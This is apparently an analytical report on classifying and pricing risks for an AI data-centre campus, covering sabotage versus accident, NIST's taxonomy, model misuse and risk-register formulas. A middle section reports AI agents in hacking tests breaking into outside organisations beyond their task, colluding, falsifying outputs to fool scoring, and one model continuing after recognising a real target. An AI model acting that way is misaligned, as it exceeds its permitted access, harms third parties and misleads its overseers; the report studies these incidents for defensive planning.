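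A four per cent probability of sabotage is far too low to accuse anyone, but it can justify a precaution. Suppose that copying the controllers' memory before a restart keeps the campus idle for another half hour, at a cost of $100,000, and that an undetected intruder would later stop the campus for three days, at a cost of $14.4 million. If the copy always exposed the intruder in time, it would be worth making whenever the probability of sabotage was above 0.7 per cent. The expected saving, before the cost of the copy, is about $620,000 with the sign and about $1,500 without it, so if the sign is absent, staff should restart the pumps without making the copy.

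### AWS's notices from the Gulf

AWS took about a day and a half to tell the public that drones had hit its data centres. An early notice on 1 March 2026, relayed in Pingoru's *Alkira incident* (2026), gave the cause as "a localized power issue" in one zone of the UAE region. Later that day, AWS added that objects had struck the data centre at around 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department then shut off the power, including the generators, according to the notice quoted by 404 Media. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting airports, ports and residential areas across the country. AWS would neither confirm nor deny a connection to the strikes when Reuters asked, according to *Amazon's cloud unit reports fire after objects hit UAE data center* (Dey and Rajan, 2026).

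On the morning of 2 March, AWS reported that a localised power issue had affected a second UAE zone (archived in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026)). Its notices for Bahrain similarly changed from software errors to a power issue within about 75 minutes (Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026)). AWS did not announce that drone strikes had caused the damage in both countries until 4:19 a.m. on 3 March, UAE time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) confirms that this was the company's first such statement.

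AWS's early notices accurately reported a power issue in the first zone, where firefighters had cut the power, but they left out the source of the event. Nobody outside AWS knows when it became sure of the source, and a company under attack has other reasons to say little, so the delay in disclosing it is poor evidence of how long the diagnosis took.

The notices also give different times for the start of the trouble. They say the zone lost power at about 4:00 p.m., the objects struck at about 4:30 and the issue started at 4:51. The discrepancy is probably due to rounding or a mistake by the person writing the notice. An investigator who took the times literally would conclude that the power went off half an hour before the impact and might look for an unrelated fault.

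When a second zone failed within a day of the first, customers could have worked out for themselves that the failures probably had a shared cause. If each of the three zones had a serious power failure once in five years, independently of the others, the chance of a second zone failing that soon would be about 1 in 900. The shared cause could have been a software bug or a grid fault, but an attack was a strong candidate because the country was under bombardment.

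AWS advised customers to move to another region before it named the cause, and by the evening of 2 March it was recommending Europe. But the choice of destination depended on the cause. After an ordinary power fault in the UAE, nearby Bahrain would have been a sensible choice, but Iranian drones had damaged a data centre there too.

### Two anchors in the Gulf of Finland

Finnish courts have had more time to consider two ships that dragged their anchors across undersea cables. The tanker Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres on 25 December 2024, damaging a power cable and four telecommunications cables. According to *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), prosecutors accused the officers of sailing with anchor gear they had a duty to know was defective, and then of ignoring a sharp drop in speed. The prosecutors did not claim that the officers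 meant to cut the cables. The brake was worn, a pin had corroded, and someone had attached a rusty securing cable to the wrong part of the machinery. The officers blamed the drop in speed on an engine problem and the weather.

Nearly three hours after the ship damaged the power cable, the Finnish authorities asked about its anchors. Two officers replied that both were up and secure, and the ship went on to damage the other four cables. It also emerged in court that the ship's voyage data recorder was not working (The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025)). The broken recorder does little to distinguish an attack from an accident, because it looks like concealment but would also be expected on a badly maintained ship.

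The district court found in October 2025 that the anchor's securing mechanism had failed. It dismissed the case because it considered the event an "incident of navigation", which only the ship's flag state or the crew's home countries can prosecute under the law of the sea. The Helsinki Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2026. According to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, it accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident but held that the crew's actions after the authorities made contact were not accidental. LB.ua's *Yle* (2026) reports that the defendants have asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. Almost two years after the event, no court has ruled on their guilt.

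The second ship, the Fitburg, dragged its anchor gear for about 130 kilometres on 31 December 2025 and damaged two telecommunications cables. Its anchor lock worked, and its anchor had been secure when it left St Petersburg. Investigators found drag marks leading towards the Russian maritime boundary. Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that the court concluded someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters, and that the captain and boatswain knew it was dragging. On 5 November 2026 the court sentenced both men to prison for aggravated sabotage. The captain plans to appeal (Lehto and Luoma, *Finland court convicts Russian captain, Azerbaijani crew member*).

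Both ships dragged an anchor over cables, so telling an accident from sabotage takes other evidence, such as the condition of the lock. One would expect a failed lock if the anchor fell and a working lock if someone lowered it. Investigators at a data centre can look for similar differences. A worn bearing supports an accident, but if a healthy pump stopped on command, someone or something must have sent the command.

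Even the Fitburg verdict leaves much unresolved. Prosecutors did not allege that the captain ordered anyone to lower the anchor, and a crew can act deliberately without instructions from a government. In August, officials from several countries had told The Record of growing confidence that the cable breaks in the region were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. But the Associated Press has tracked about 200 hostile incidents across Europe that Western officials blame on Russia (Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026)). Using that number as a base rate calls for caution, because it is a count of accusations, some of which may be wrong.

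People who expect sabotage can mistake ordinary trespass for it. In the summer of 2024, a group of young people broke into an unfinished water treatment plant at Sulkavuori in Finland. According to MTV Uutiset, the break-in caused little concern until a video from inside the plant spread online and people began to worry about hybrid warfare. A court later convicted one of the intruders, who was 17 at the time.

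### Mixed causes

Some events are partly accident and partly attack. Suppose two pumps cool ten halls of the example campus, and either pump can cool all ten alone. One wears out, and nobody replaces it. Two days later, an intruder who has seen the alarm shuts off the second pump. The campus loses $2.4 million a day, assuming the training job can restart on the other ten halls.

Replacing the worn pump would have prevented the entire loss, and so would keeping the intruder out. The register should therefore name both causes but count the $2.4 million only once. NIST also uses the term "predisposing condition" for a feature of a site that makes harm more or less likely once an event has begun, such as a location in a flood zone. Here the worn pump is a vulnerability that a technician can fix in a day. Having ten halls share one cooling plant is a predisposing condition, and changing it could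 mean rebuilding.

An attack can also set off accidental harm, as happened in the Gulf. The drones started fires, firefighters cut the power, and water from fire suppression damaged equipment. If a technician records only the water damage to a server, a manager might respond by ordering better pipes. Tracing the whole chain of events gives the owner more ways to reduce the next loss. The owner cannot stop every drone but may be able to divide the building so that firefighters can cut power to one hall at a time, or choose a suppression system that uses less water.

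Insurers also have to trace the chain of causes behind a loss. An ordinary property policy might cover water damage but exclude war, and the water came from fighting a fire that a drone had started. English courts generally apply the exclusion if an excluded cause and a covered one contribute about equally to a loss, though the policy's wording can change this.

As the Court of Appeal understood it, Eagle S was mixed in a different way, because what may have begun as an accident stopped being one once the crew had been warned. A single label for the whole voyage would hide that change. If a technician at the example campus closes the wrong valve by mistake and then lies about it for three hours while the halls overheat, the register needs separate entries for the mistake and the lie.

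### Recording a cause as unknown

Staff can use the following procedure when the cause is unclear.

1. Record the event first: what stopped, when it stopped and which clock gave the time. Enter the cause as "unknown".
2. Before repairs begin, copy any evidence they would destroy, unless the delay would endanger people or cost more than the evidence is worth. Keep the failed part.
3. List the possible causes and give each a rough probability, with the reasons. Someone who would gain from a particular answer should not make this estimate alone.
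4. Act according to probabilities set in advance. The campus might change passwords and warn its other sites at 1 per cent, for example, and assume a second attack is coming at 20 per cent. Legal duties to report apply whatever these thresholds are.
5. Review the entry whenever new evidence arrives, and in any case after one day, three days and a month. Add each revision below the last, with its date and author, and delete nothing.
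6. Record separately whether someone acted on purpose and who sponsored them. Evidence may settle the first point and leave the second unknown for years.

The causes of some incidents will stay unknown. In its yearly statistics, the operator can divide each of these incidents among its possible causes, so that an outage with a 12 per cent probability of sabotage counts as 0.12 of an attack. If staff instead recorded every unexplained outage as an equipment fault, the records would show no sabotage, and analysts would use that to dismiss the next warning sign.

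In the invented example below, ten halls have lost cooling, and staff start from the peacetime chance of sabotage, 1 in 1,000. The login is 45 times as common in sabotage as in accidents, and the mismatched firmware is 50 times as common. The contractor's explanation is 16 times as common in accidents as in sabotage, and the manufacturer's admission is 50 times as common.

| Time since the failure | New evidence | Probability of sabotage | Recorded cause |
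|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None yet | 0.1% | Unknown |
| 3 hours | An unexplained login came just before the failure | 4.3% | Unknown, possible sabotage |
| 1 day | A contractor explains that he logged in for maintenance | 0.3% | Unknown, probably an accident |
| 3 days | The pump controller's firmware differs from the manufacturer's published copy | 12% | Unknown, possible sabotage |
| 2 weeks | The manufacturer admits sending out a faulty update unannounced | 0.3% | Software fault |

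If staff had closed the case after the contractor's explanation, they might never have checked the firmware, and the faulty update would have remained on every other pump.

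## Where model misuse and AI agents' own actions fit

Model misuse is the harmful use of a working model by someone who has access to it. It can go on for months without stopping or damaging anything at the site, so staff may have no event to record and investigate, as they would when faulty firmware stops a pump.

Suppose the example campus has finished training its model and now serves it to the public. A paying customer asks for 5,000 invented comments about an election, and the model writes them. The harm falls on voters who may never have heard of the company. Within the campus, the customer was authorised to log in, the accelerators worked normally and the answer arrived on time. If the request used one accelerator for a minute, it cost the campus about three cents.

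If a model gave a customer a harmful answer, a risk register that prices lost computing time would record no loss. The three security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability would also be met, because only the customer received the answer, nobody altered any data and the service kept running. The Defense Department's tiers rank assets by what happens when they stop working, but misuse depends on the assets working. A spare cooling plant, for example, would improve the campus's availability and slightly increase the number of harmful requests it could answer.

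### Testing misuse against NIST's definition

NIST's guide covers harm to outsiders. One purpose of an assessment is to identify threats "directed through organizations against other organizations or the Nation", and the guide also counts harm to individuals. If intruders used the campus's computers to attack a bank, the bank's losses would belong in the assessment.

But the definition of a threat covers only harm that happens through an information system, by "unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure, or modification of information, and/or denial of service". Whether misuse fits therefore depends on what the customer does with the model's answer. A customer who uses it to break into a hospital's records gains unauthorised access, so this is a threat against the hospital, directed through the AI company. The same is true of a customer who uses the model to write emails that trick the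 hospital's staff into giving up their passwords. Asking how to make a nerve agent does not fit, because the injuries would come from a chemical, not a computer breach. Propaganda does not fit either, because it works by persuading its readers.

A developer could try to stretch the definition by arguing that its terms of use forbid weapons research, so a customer who asks about weapons has exceeded their authorised access. What counts as a threat would then depend on each company's terms, and a company could shorten its list of threats by permitting more. A better argument is that the weapons information in the model is restricted, so revealing it is an unauthorised disclosure. This is reasonable if the developer deliberately withheld the information, but less so if anyone can find it in a library. The argument does not cover propaganda, because the model writes new text rather than disclosing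 restricted information.

Even with a wider definition, the rest of the guide would be of little use. NIST lists customers as possible adversaries, but it describes adversaries as people who exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers, and the customer who wants propaganda is exploiting the company's product instead. This gap is not surprising, because the guide dates from 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

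### A spying campaign that fits

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The spies told the model that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

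Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for others to check its account. If the account is right, the campaign meets every part of NIST's definition, because the spies used Anthropic's service to gain unauthorised access to other organisations' information.

The data centres that ran the model lost nothing. The victims would record a loss of confidentiality from an ordinary attack by a state. On the example campus, the only evidence would be in customer accounts and the text of customers' requests, which the engineers who monitor the pumps and switches have no reason to read.

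### What OpenAI's agents reached

An AI agent takes actions through software tools, so it can cause harm that no customer asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some safeguards and run the agents in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet.

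According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one production machine. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. The company says its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

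OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that errors in the test made impossible, and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

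The two reports disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring program worked. The difference matters to operators because, if METR is right, agents could target any system with information about the test, not only those that store answers.

The agents do not seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. One of its investigators, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group. This contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating.

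METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable". They could not run the model that did most of the hacking, and their remit did not cover how its training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

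### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into one of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The most serious breach exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. The third breach compromised a company's internet-facing application. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the breach.

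Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that hosted the tests. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model, an internal research model, stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

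Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. The open connection explains how the models reached the internet. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued, although in two of its four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it published details that count against its conclusion.

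Six runs in 141,006 is one in about 23,500. At that rate, a million similar tests a year would lead to about 43 breaches, but the estimate is unreliable. Four of the six runs hit the same company because it shared a name with the fictional target, so they are not independent. A new model could also have a very different rate.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is real. There is some evidence of a wider problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These cases vary in seriousness, and their frequency can't be calculated without the total number of runs.

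### Attacker, human error, software failure or outside event

None of NIST's four types of threat source fits these incidents well, but the adversarial type is closest to what the agents did. They looked for weaknesses, used stolen access and worked together. They also found new routes when old ones closed, which NIST would call threat shifting in a human attacker. After an outage in early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and it blocked the weaknesses they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within two days agents had reached the internet through a different weakness.

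But NIST defines an adversary as an "individual, group, organization, or government", and rates its intent by how much it wants to harm or exploit the victim. The agents were trying to get a passing score. The break-in has features of both a hazard and an attack, because the agents acted on purpose but without hostility, and no person had told them to break in.

Human error fits the Anthropic incidents better. Two companies misunderstood each other and left a connection open, and no breach would have happened otherwise. OpenAI's staff also made mistakes. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, on-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. These mistakes made the break-in possible but do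 not fully explain it. The Uptime Institute's approach works better here because it treats human error as a contributing factor instead of a separate cause.

An operator might also record a software failure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident database, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by badly configured tests. The entry is weak support because AI wrote its summary and the OECD does not present the database as its official view. NIST's structural type includes software that fails under abnormal conditions, and an impossible task might count as such a condition. But an agent can look for another route after an engineer fixes the first one, unlike an ordinary software fault, so the past frequency of such faults is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

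NIST's rating scale for accidents and faults is also a problem because it is based on how much of the organisation's own computing they affect. If the example campus's agents broke into another company and left the campus running normally, the incident would get the lowest rating.

OpenAI could not call the incident an outside event, because it controlled both the agents and the machines they ran on. The agents did come from outside Hugging Face, but NIST's environmental type covers disasters and failed utilities, not intruders. Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any attacker, and the adversarial label was useful for that even if it misdescribed the source. The company that ran the agents and the company they broke into can therefore need to label the same event differently in their registers.

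### Whether to treat an agent as an insider

AI agents, like human insiders, start with access to internal systems. An agent that helps researchers on the example campus might hold working passwords, run code and read internal files. The draft SL5 standard treats AI models as a distinct form of insider threat. Many of the usual protections against human insiders also apply to agents. A company can limit each agent's access, record its actions and require a person to approve the riskiest ones.

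The July incident supports this approach. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had been using the same credential for an internal service, although few companies would let hundreds of employees share one. OpenAI now recommends measures that would also make sense for a company worried about a dishonest engineer: giving each account only the access it needs, separating systems from one another, and never relying on a single control.

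Agents also tried to falsify their records, as a saboteur might. METR found false outputs in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7 per cent. Those it saw were small tests meant to fool the scoring program, not people. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Even so, an investigator should check an agent's own record against logs the agent cannot change.

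There are also good reasons not to treat an agent as an insider. Background checks, wages and the fear of prison influence employees but not software. The label can shift blame from the company to the agent, and it poorly describes an incident in which a company gave agents impossible tasks in a test, turned off safeguards and let the test continue after an alarm.

The earlier estimate for human insiders assumed that 200 employees decide independently whether to steal the weights. Agents that run on the same model are less independent, because they share its tendencies and may influence one another. If each of 1,000 agents misbehaved independently at the rate in Anthropic's records, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4 per cent. Yet of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly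 joined in. This was a common-cause failure. Adding a second agent to supervise the first might give little protection if both used the same model.

One advantage of copies is that analysts can test them thousands of times, while no company can measure an employee's honesty this way. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Such tests can be misleading, because a model may act differently when it takes its surroundings for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did.

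The insider label is therefore useful for choosing protections but not for estimating likelihood or assigning blame. An operator can assume that an agent might use any access it has, as it would with a privileged employee. To estimate likelihood, the operator needs test results, the number of agents running on the same model and a record of what they can access. NIST lets organisations adapt its taxonomy, so the simplest solution is to add "AI agent" as a fifth type of source and assess it by those three measures instead of intent.

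### Classifications made for AI

Three classifications designed for AI handle these cases more easily. The US Department of Homeland Security published one in April 2024, in guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. It separates attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. An owner can apply it without much knowledge of AI, and it puts poisoned training data and badly designed agents in different groups. But it concerns harm to infrastructure, so election propaganda written on the example campus would be outside its scope, as would most weapons advice.

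Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed another in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way that its makers did not intend, and misuse happens when people use AI to do harm. They argued that these two categories look only at the last step before the harm. They therefore added structural risk, in which AI changes people's circumstances or incentives so that harm becomes more likely even if no system fails and nobody means harm. For example, competition might push every developer to shorten its safety tests. (NIST uses "structural" in a different sense.)

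A structural explanation can include causes that an incident report leaves out. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and an investigator could reasonably ask whether commercial pressure influenced that decision. But each entry in a register needs to be an event with a rate and a cost. "Competition between developers" has neither, so it works better as a reason to raise the estimates for several other entries.

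The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons, so it covers the cases that NIST's definition leaves out. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face incident falls between these two kinds of malfunction, because it was more serious than ordinary unreliability but OpenAI regained control. The report's systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, are too broad for any one site to manage.

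| Event | NIST | Homeland Security | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies use a model to break into companies | Adversarial | Attack using AI, if the target is infrastructure | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A customer gets advice on making a weapon | Outside the definition | Attack using AI, if the target is infrastructure | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Agents break into another company during a test | No good fit | Failure of AI design or implementation | Accident | Malfunction |
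| An outsider poisons the training data | Adversarial | Attack on AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| A cooling pump wears out | Structural | None | None | None |

The entries are judgements, and the same word can mean different things in different works. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines misuse as harm caused by malicious or incautious people, whether deliberately or by accident. If a researcher carelessly gave an agent too much access and it caused harm, that could count as misuse under this definition, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call it an accident.

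As the last row shows, none of these classifications can replace NIST's. They sort events by AI's role in them, so they don't cover a worn pump, a flood or most drone strikes.

### One threat model or two

An operator can add misuse and agent incidents to the site's threat model or cover them in a separate one. The best argument for adding them is that agents can damage the site. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made a shared service inside OpenAI's research environment unavailable. NIST's list of reasons why a server might go offline does not include AI agents, so an engineer who relied on it might not check what the agents were doing.

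Containing an incident can also mean losing computing time. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that had done most of the hacking. If a similar incident idled the example campus for a week, the owner would lose $33.6 million, more than three times the loss in the earlier example of a two-day grid failure. A single threat model also makes it less likely that the security team and the AI researchers will each leave responsibility for agents to the other.

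Misuse is harder to add to the site's register, which measures losses to the owner. Harm to outsiders counts only through the fines, lawsuits and lost customers it causes. If a propaganda campaign changed an election but cost the owner only $100,000, it would rank below an hour of downtime in a register kept in dollars. Estimating misuse also requires people who study customers' requests and test what a model will do, and maintenance logs would be of little use to them.

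Misuse also isn't tied to a particular site. If four campuses serve the same model, a customer could misuse it through any of them, and the same risk might be counted four times, once in each campus's risk register. Some developers publish their models' weights, so misuse may happen on computers they don't control. A cloud company that rents out a campus may not be allowed to read its tenants' requests.

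The better solution is to keep two threat models and divide the entries by who suffers the harm. Damage that agents do to the campus goes in the site's model, while misuse and any harm that agents do to outsiders go in the other. An incident like the one in July would have an entry in each, with the same reference number, so that nobody treats the two entries as unrelated. The drawback is that two teams have to keep their records consistent. A small company with one team might reasonably use a single document with two measures of harm.

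The two threat models need links wherever they rely on the same controls, such as checks on new customers. These checks might identify a spy who plans to misuse the AI model, or someone who wants to rent enough accelerators to make the campus's power demand swing dangerously. If only the misuse team set the rules, it might check people who use the AI model and overlook those who rent the hardware.

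Logs are another shared control. The evidence of Anthropic's earliest breach had existed since April, but nobody recognised it until the review in July. A site that deleted such records after 60 days to save storage would have lost it. Someone also has to read the logs, and both teams need to agree on who does.

Shutdown is the control most likely to cause conflict. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They expect it to help against terrorism and geopolitical instability as well as loss of control. Many people would reject the worldwide halt they favour, but one control can also address several threats on a single campus. The ability to stop a model quickly is useful against a rogue agent, a customer planning an attack or a thief copying the weights.

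The availability team has spent its budget on keeping the same machines running, and each hour of shutdown from a false alarm costs $200,000. The owner therefore has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown and how much evidence they need. The site's threat model also needs to cover the shutdown control, because an intruder who reached it could idle the campus without tampering with the pumps.

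## Combining the estimates into one risk register

The example campus now has dollar estimates for faults and floods, a wide range for military strikes, and only ratings for theft and tampering. To compare them, its owner needs a risk register, which is a list that gives each risk a likelihood and a cost. Many analysts combine the two with one formula, which works much better for floods than for attacks.

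### The usual formula

The formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the chance that a harmful event starts in a given year, vulnerability is the chance that it then does damage, and consequence is the cost of the damage.

Suppose the river beside the campus has a 2 per cent chance each year of rising high enough to test the flood wall, and the wall then has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the campus closes for 120 days and loses $576 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $576 million, or about $5.8 million a year. A stronger wall with a 10 per cent chance of failing would cut this to about $1.2 million, because the wall's strength does not affect how often the river rises.

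Forecasters applied this reasoning to floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Even for floods, the three terms are not completely independent. The council notes that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood comes. That building takes years, whereas a saboteur who finds a stronger wall can attack a nearby substation the same night. An owner who multiplied the old threat by the new vulnerability would therefore overestimate how much the wall reduces risk.

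### The 2010 review

The National Research Council reviewed six of Homeland Security's models and methods at Congress's request. It judged the models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art because they used extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. It found that none of the methods for risks other than natural disasters were yet adequate to support the department's decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested.

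The council kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise information, but it called their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. An analyst could in principle estimate how the three terms vary together and still multiply them. Feedback is harder to handle, because each new defence changes what the attacker will do next.

Some uses of the formula were very crude. When FEMA awarded grants, it set vulnerability at 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess each one. It gave threat a weight of only 10 or 20 per cent, and population dominated the rest, so the result was close to a population count. The department may have improved its methods since 2010, but the objection to simple multiplication would apply even if it did the work well.

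### A counterexample

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had already criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He and Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School later worked through a counterexample in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

An attacker can carry out plan A against port A or plan B against port B, but not both. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which would cut them to 200,000 at either port.

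An analyst using the formula would expect the attacker to choose B, and would set the threat at 1 for B and 0 for A. Defending only B would then save an average of 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Splitting the budget would save 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000), so defending only B looks better.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. The attacker uses plan B if it will, which has a 60 per cent chance, and otherwise tries plan A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Splitting the budget would now save the same 480,000 lives at B and another 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 96,000, at A, for a total of 576,000. Defending only B would still save 540,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but relying on them led to the worse choice because they left out what the attacker could learn.

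Similarly, an intruder who has spent months inside an AI campus's cooling controls may know which attacks would work, while the owner does not.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, 46 per cent of type A attacks succeed but only 11 per cent of type B attacks do, so the defender strengthens its protection against A. But skilled attackers made most of the type A attempts, and unskilled attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. Type B is easier for both groups. Skilled attackers succeed 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while unskilled attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Strengthening protection against A therefore pushes attackers towards B, which roughly doubles each group's success rate.

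### The defenders' reply

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who had defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Ezell and colleagues accept that attackers adapt, so they propose estimating the probability of an attack under current defences, estimating it again after each new defence, and showing decision-makers both figures. They also point out that experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give either one a probability.

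One argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that they are clearer than words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant a 65% chance, far higher than the State Department had understood. When he asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Re-estimating after each change accounts for the saboteur's move to the substation if the analyst foresees it. It does not work for the two ports, because the attacker's discovery is secret. Brown and Cox argued in a rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts cannot allow for knowledge that only the attacker has.

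*Danger Zone*, a recent review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, objects that such criticism assumes the attacker knows the defender's estimates, and that it implies nobody should calculate probabilities. The first point is a fair reply to one of Brown and Cox's other examples, in which the attacker reads the defender's ranking of five attacks and picks the middle one, but it does not answer the port example, where the defender's estimates can stay secret. The review is right, however, that a verbal rating is also a rough estimate of probability. An owner who writes "low" instead of "0.1 per cent" has still made a guess, and as Kent found, readers may misunderstand the word.

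### Games, scenarios and ranges

Analysts can use game theory to include the attacker's reactions. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best result after that response. US agencies have used game-theory models to schedule air marshals and vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, according to *Danger Zone*. Many of these models assume that attackers are rational and that both sides have full information, so an analyst who misjudges what the attacker wants may choose the wrong defence.

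Scenario analysis avoids estimating the chance that someone attacks. Slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, rank attack scenarios by difficulty and consequences, and treat those that are both easy and damaging as high risks. For the example campus, a team would describe how someone might stop the pumps and what skills, access and money this would take. Engineers can test much of that description. But the method gives no annual cost to compare with that of a flood, and the National Research Council warns that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning.

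Analysts can also replace single numbers with ranges. In *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, Kantor (2019) treats threat, vulnerability and consequence as uncertain quantities and gives formulas that turn experts' estimates into probability distributions. Brown and Cox prefer to list every probability that fits what the defender knows, then choose the defence whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. The table applies this method to their two ports.

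| What the attacker can learn before acting | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether plan B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is better if the attacker can learn nothing, but it could lead to 342,000 expected deaths, compared with at most 144,000 if the defender splits the budget. A cautious defender would therefore split the budget, accepting 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be poorly informed.

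In a risk register, the formula is adequate for pump failures and river floods, but scenarios and ranges are better for attacks. Ezell and colleagues also conclude that no single model covers every terrorism risk.

### The register for the example campus

The register below includes only the cost of lost computing time, at $4.8 million a day. The fault rate comes from published logs of large training jobs. The flood gets past the wall once in 100 years on average. The strike closes the campus for two years.

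| Risk | Chance or rate per year | Cost of one event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine faults | About 17,500 | About $8,200 | $143 million |
| Serious failure inside the site | 1.7% | $2 million to $456 million | $0.03 million to $7.8 million |
| Storm that stops both grid power and fuel deliveries | 1.2% | $58 million | $0.7 million |
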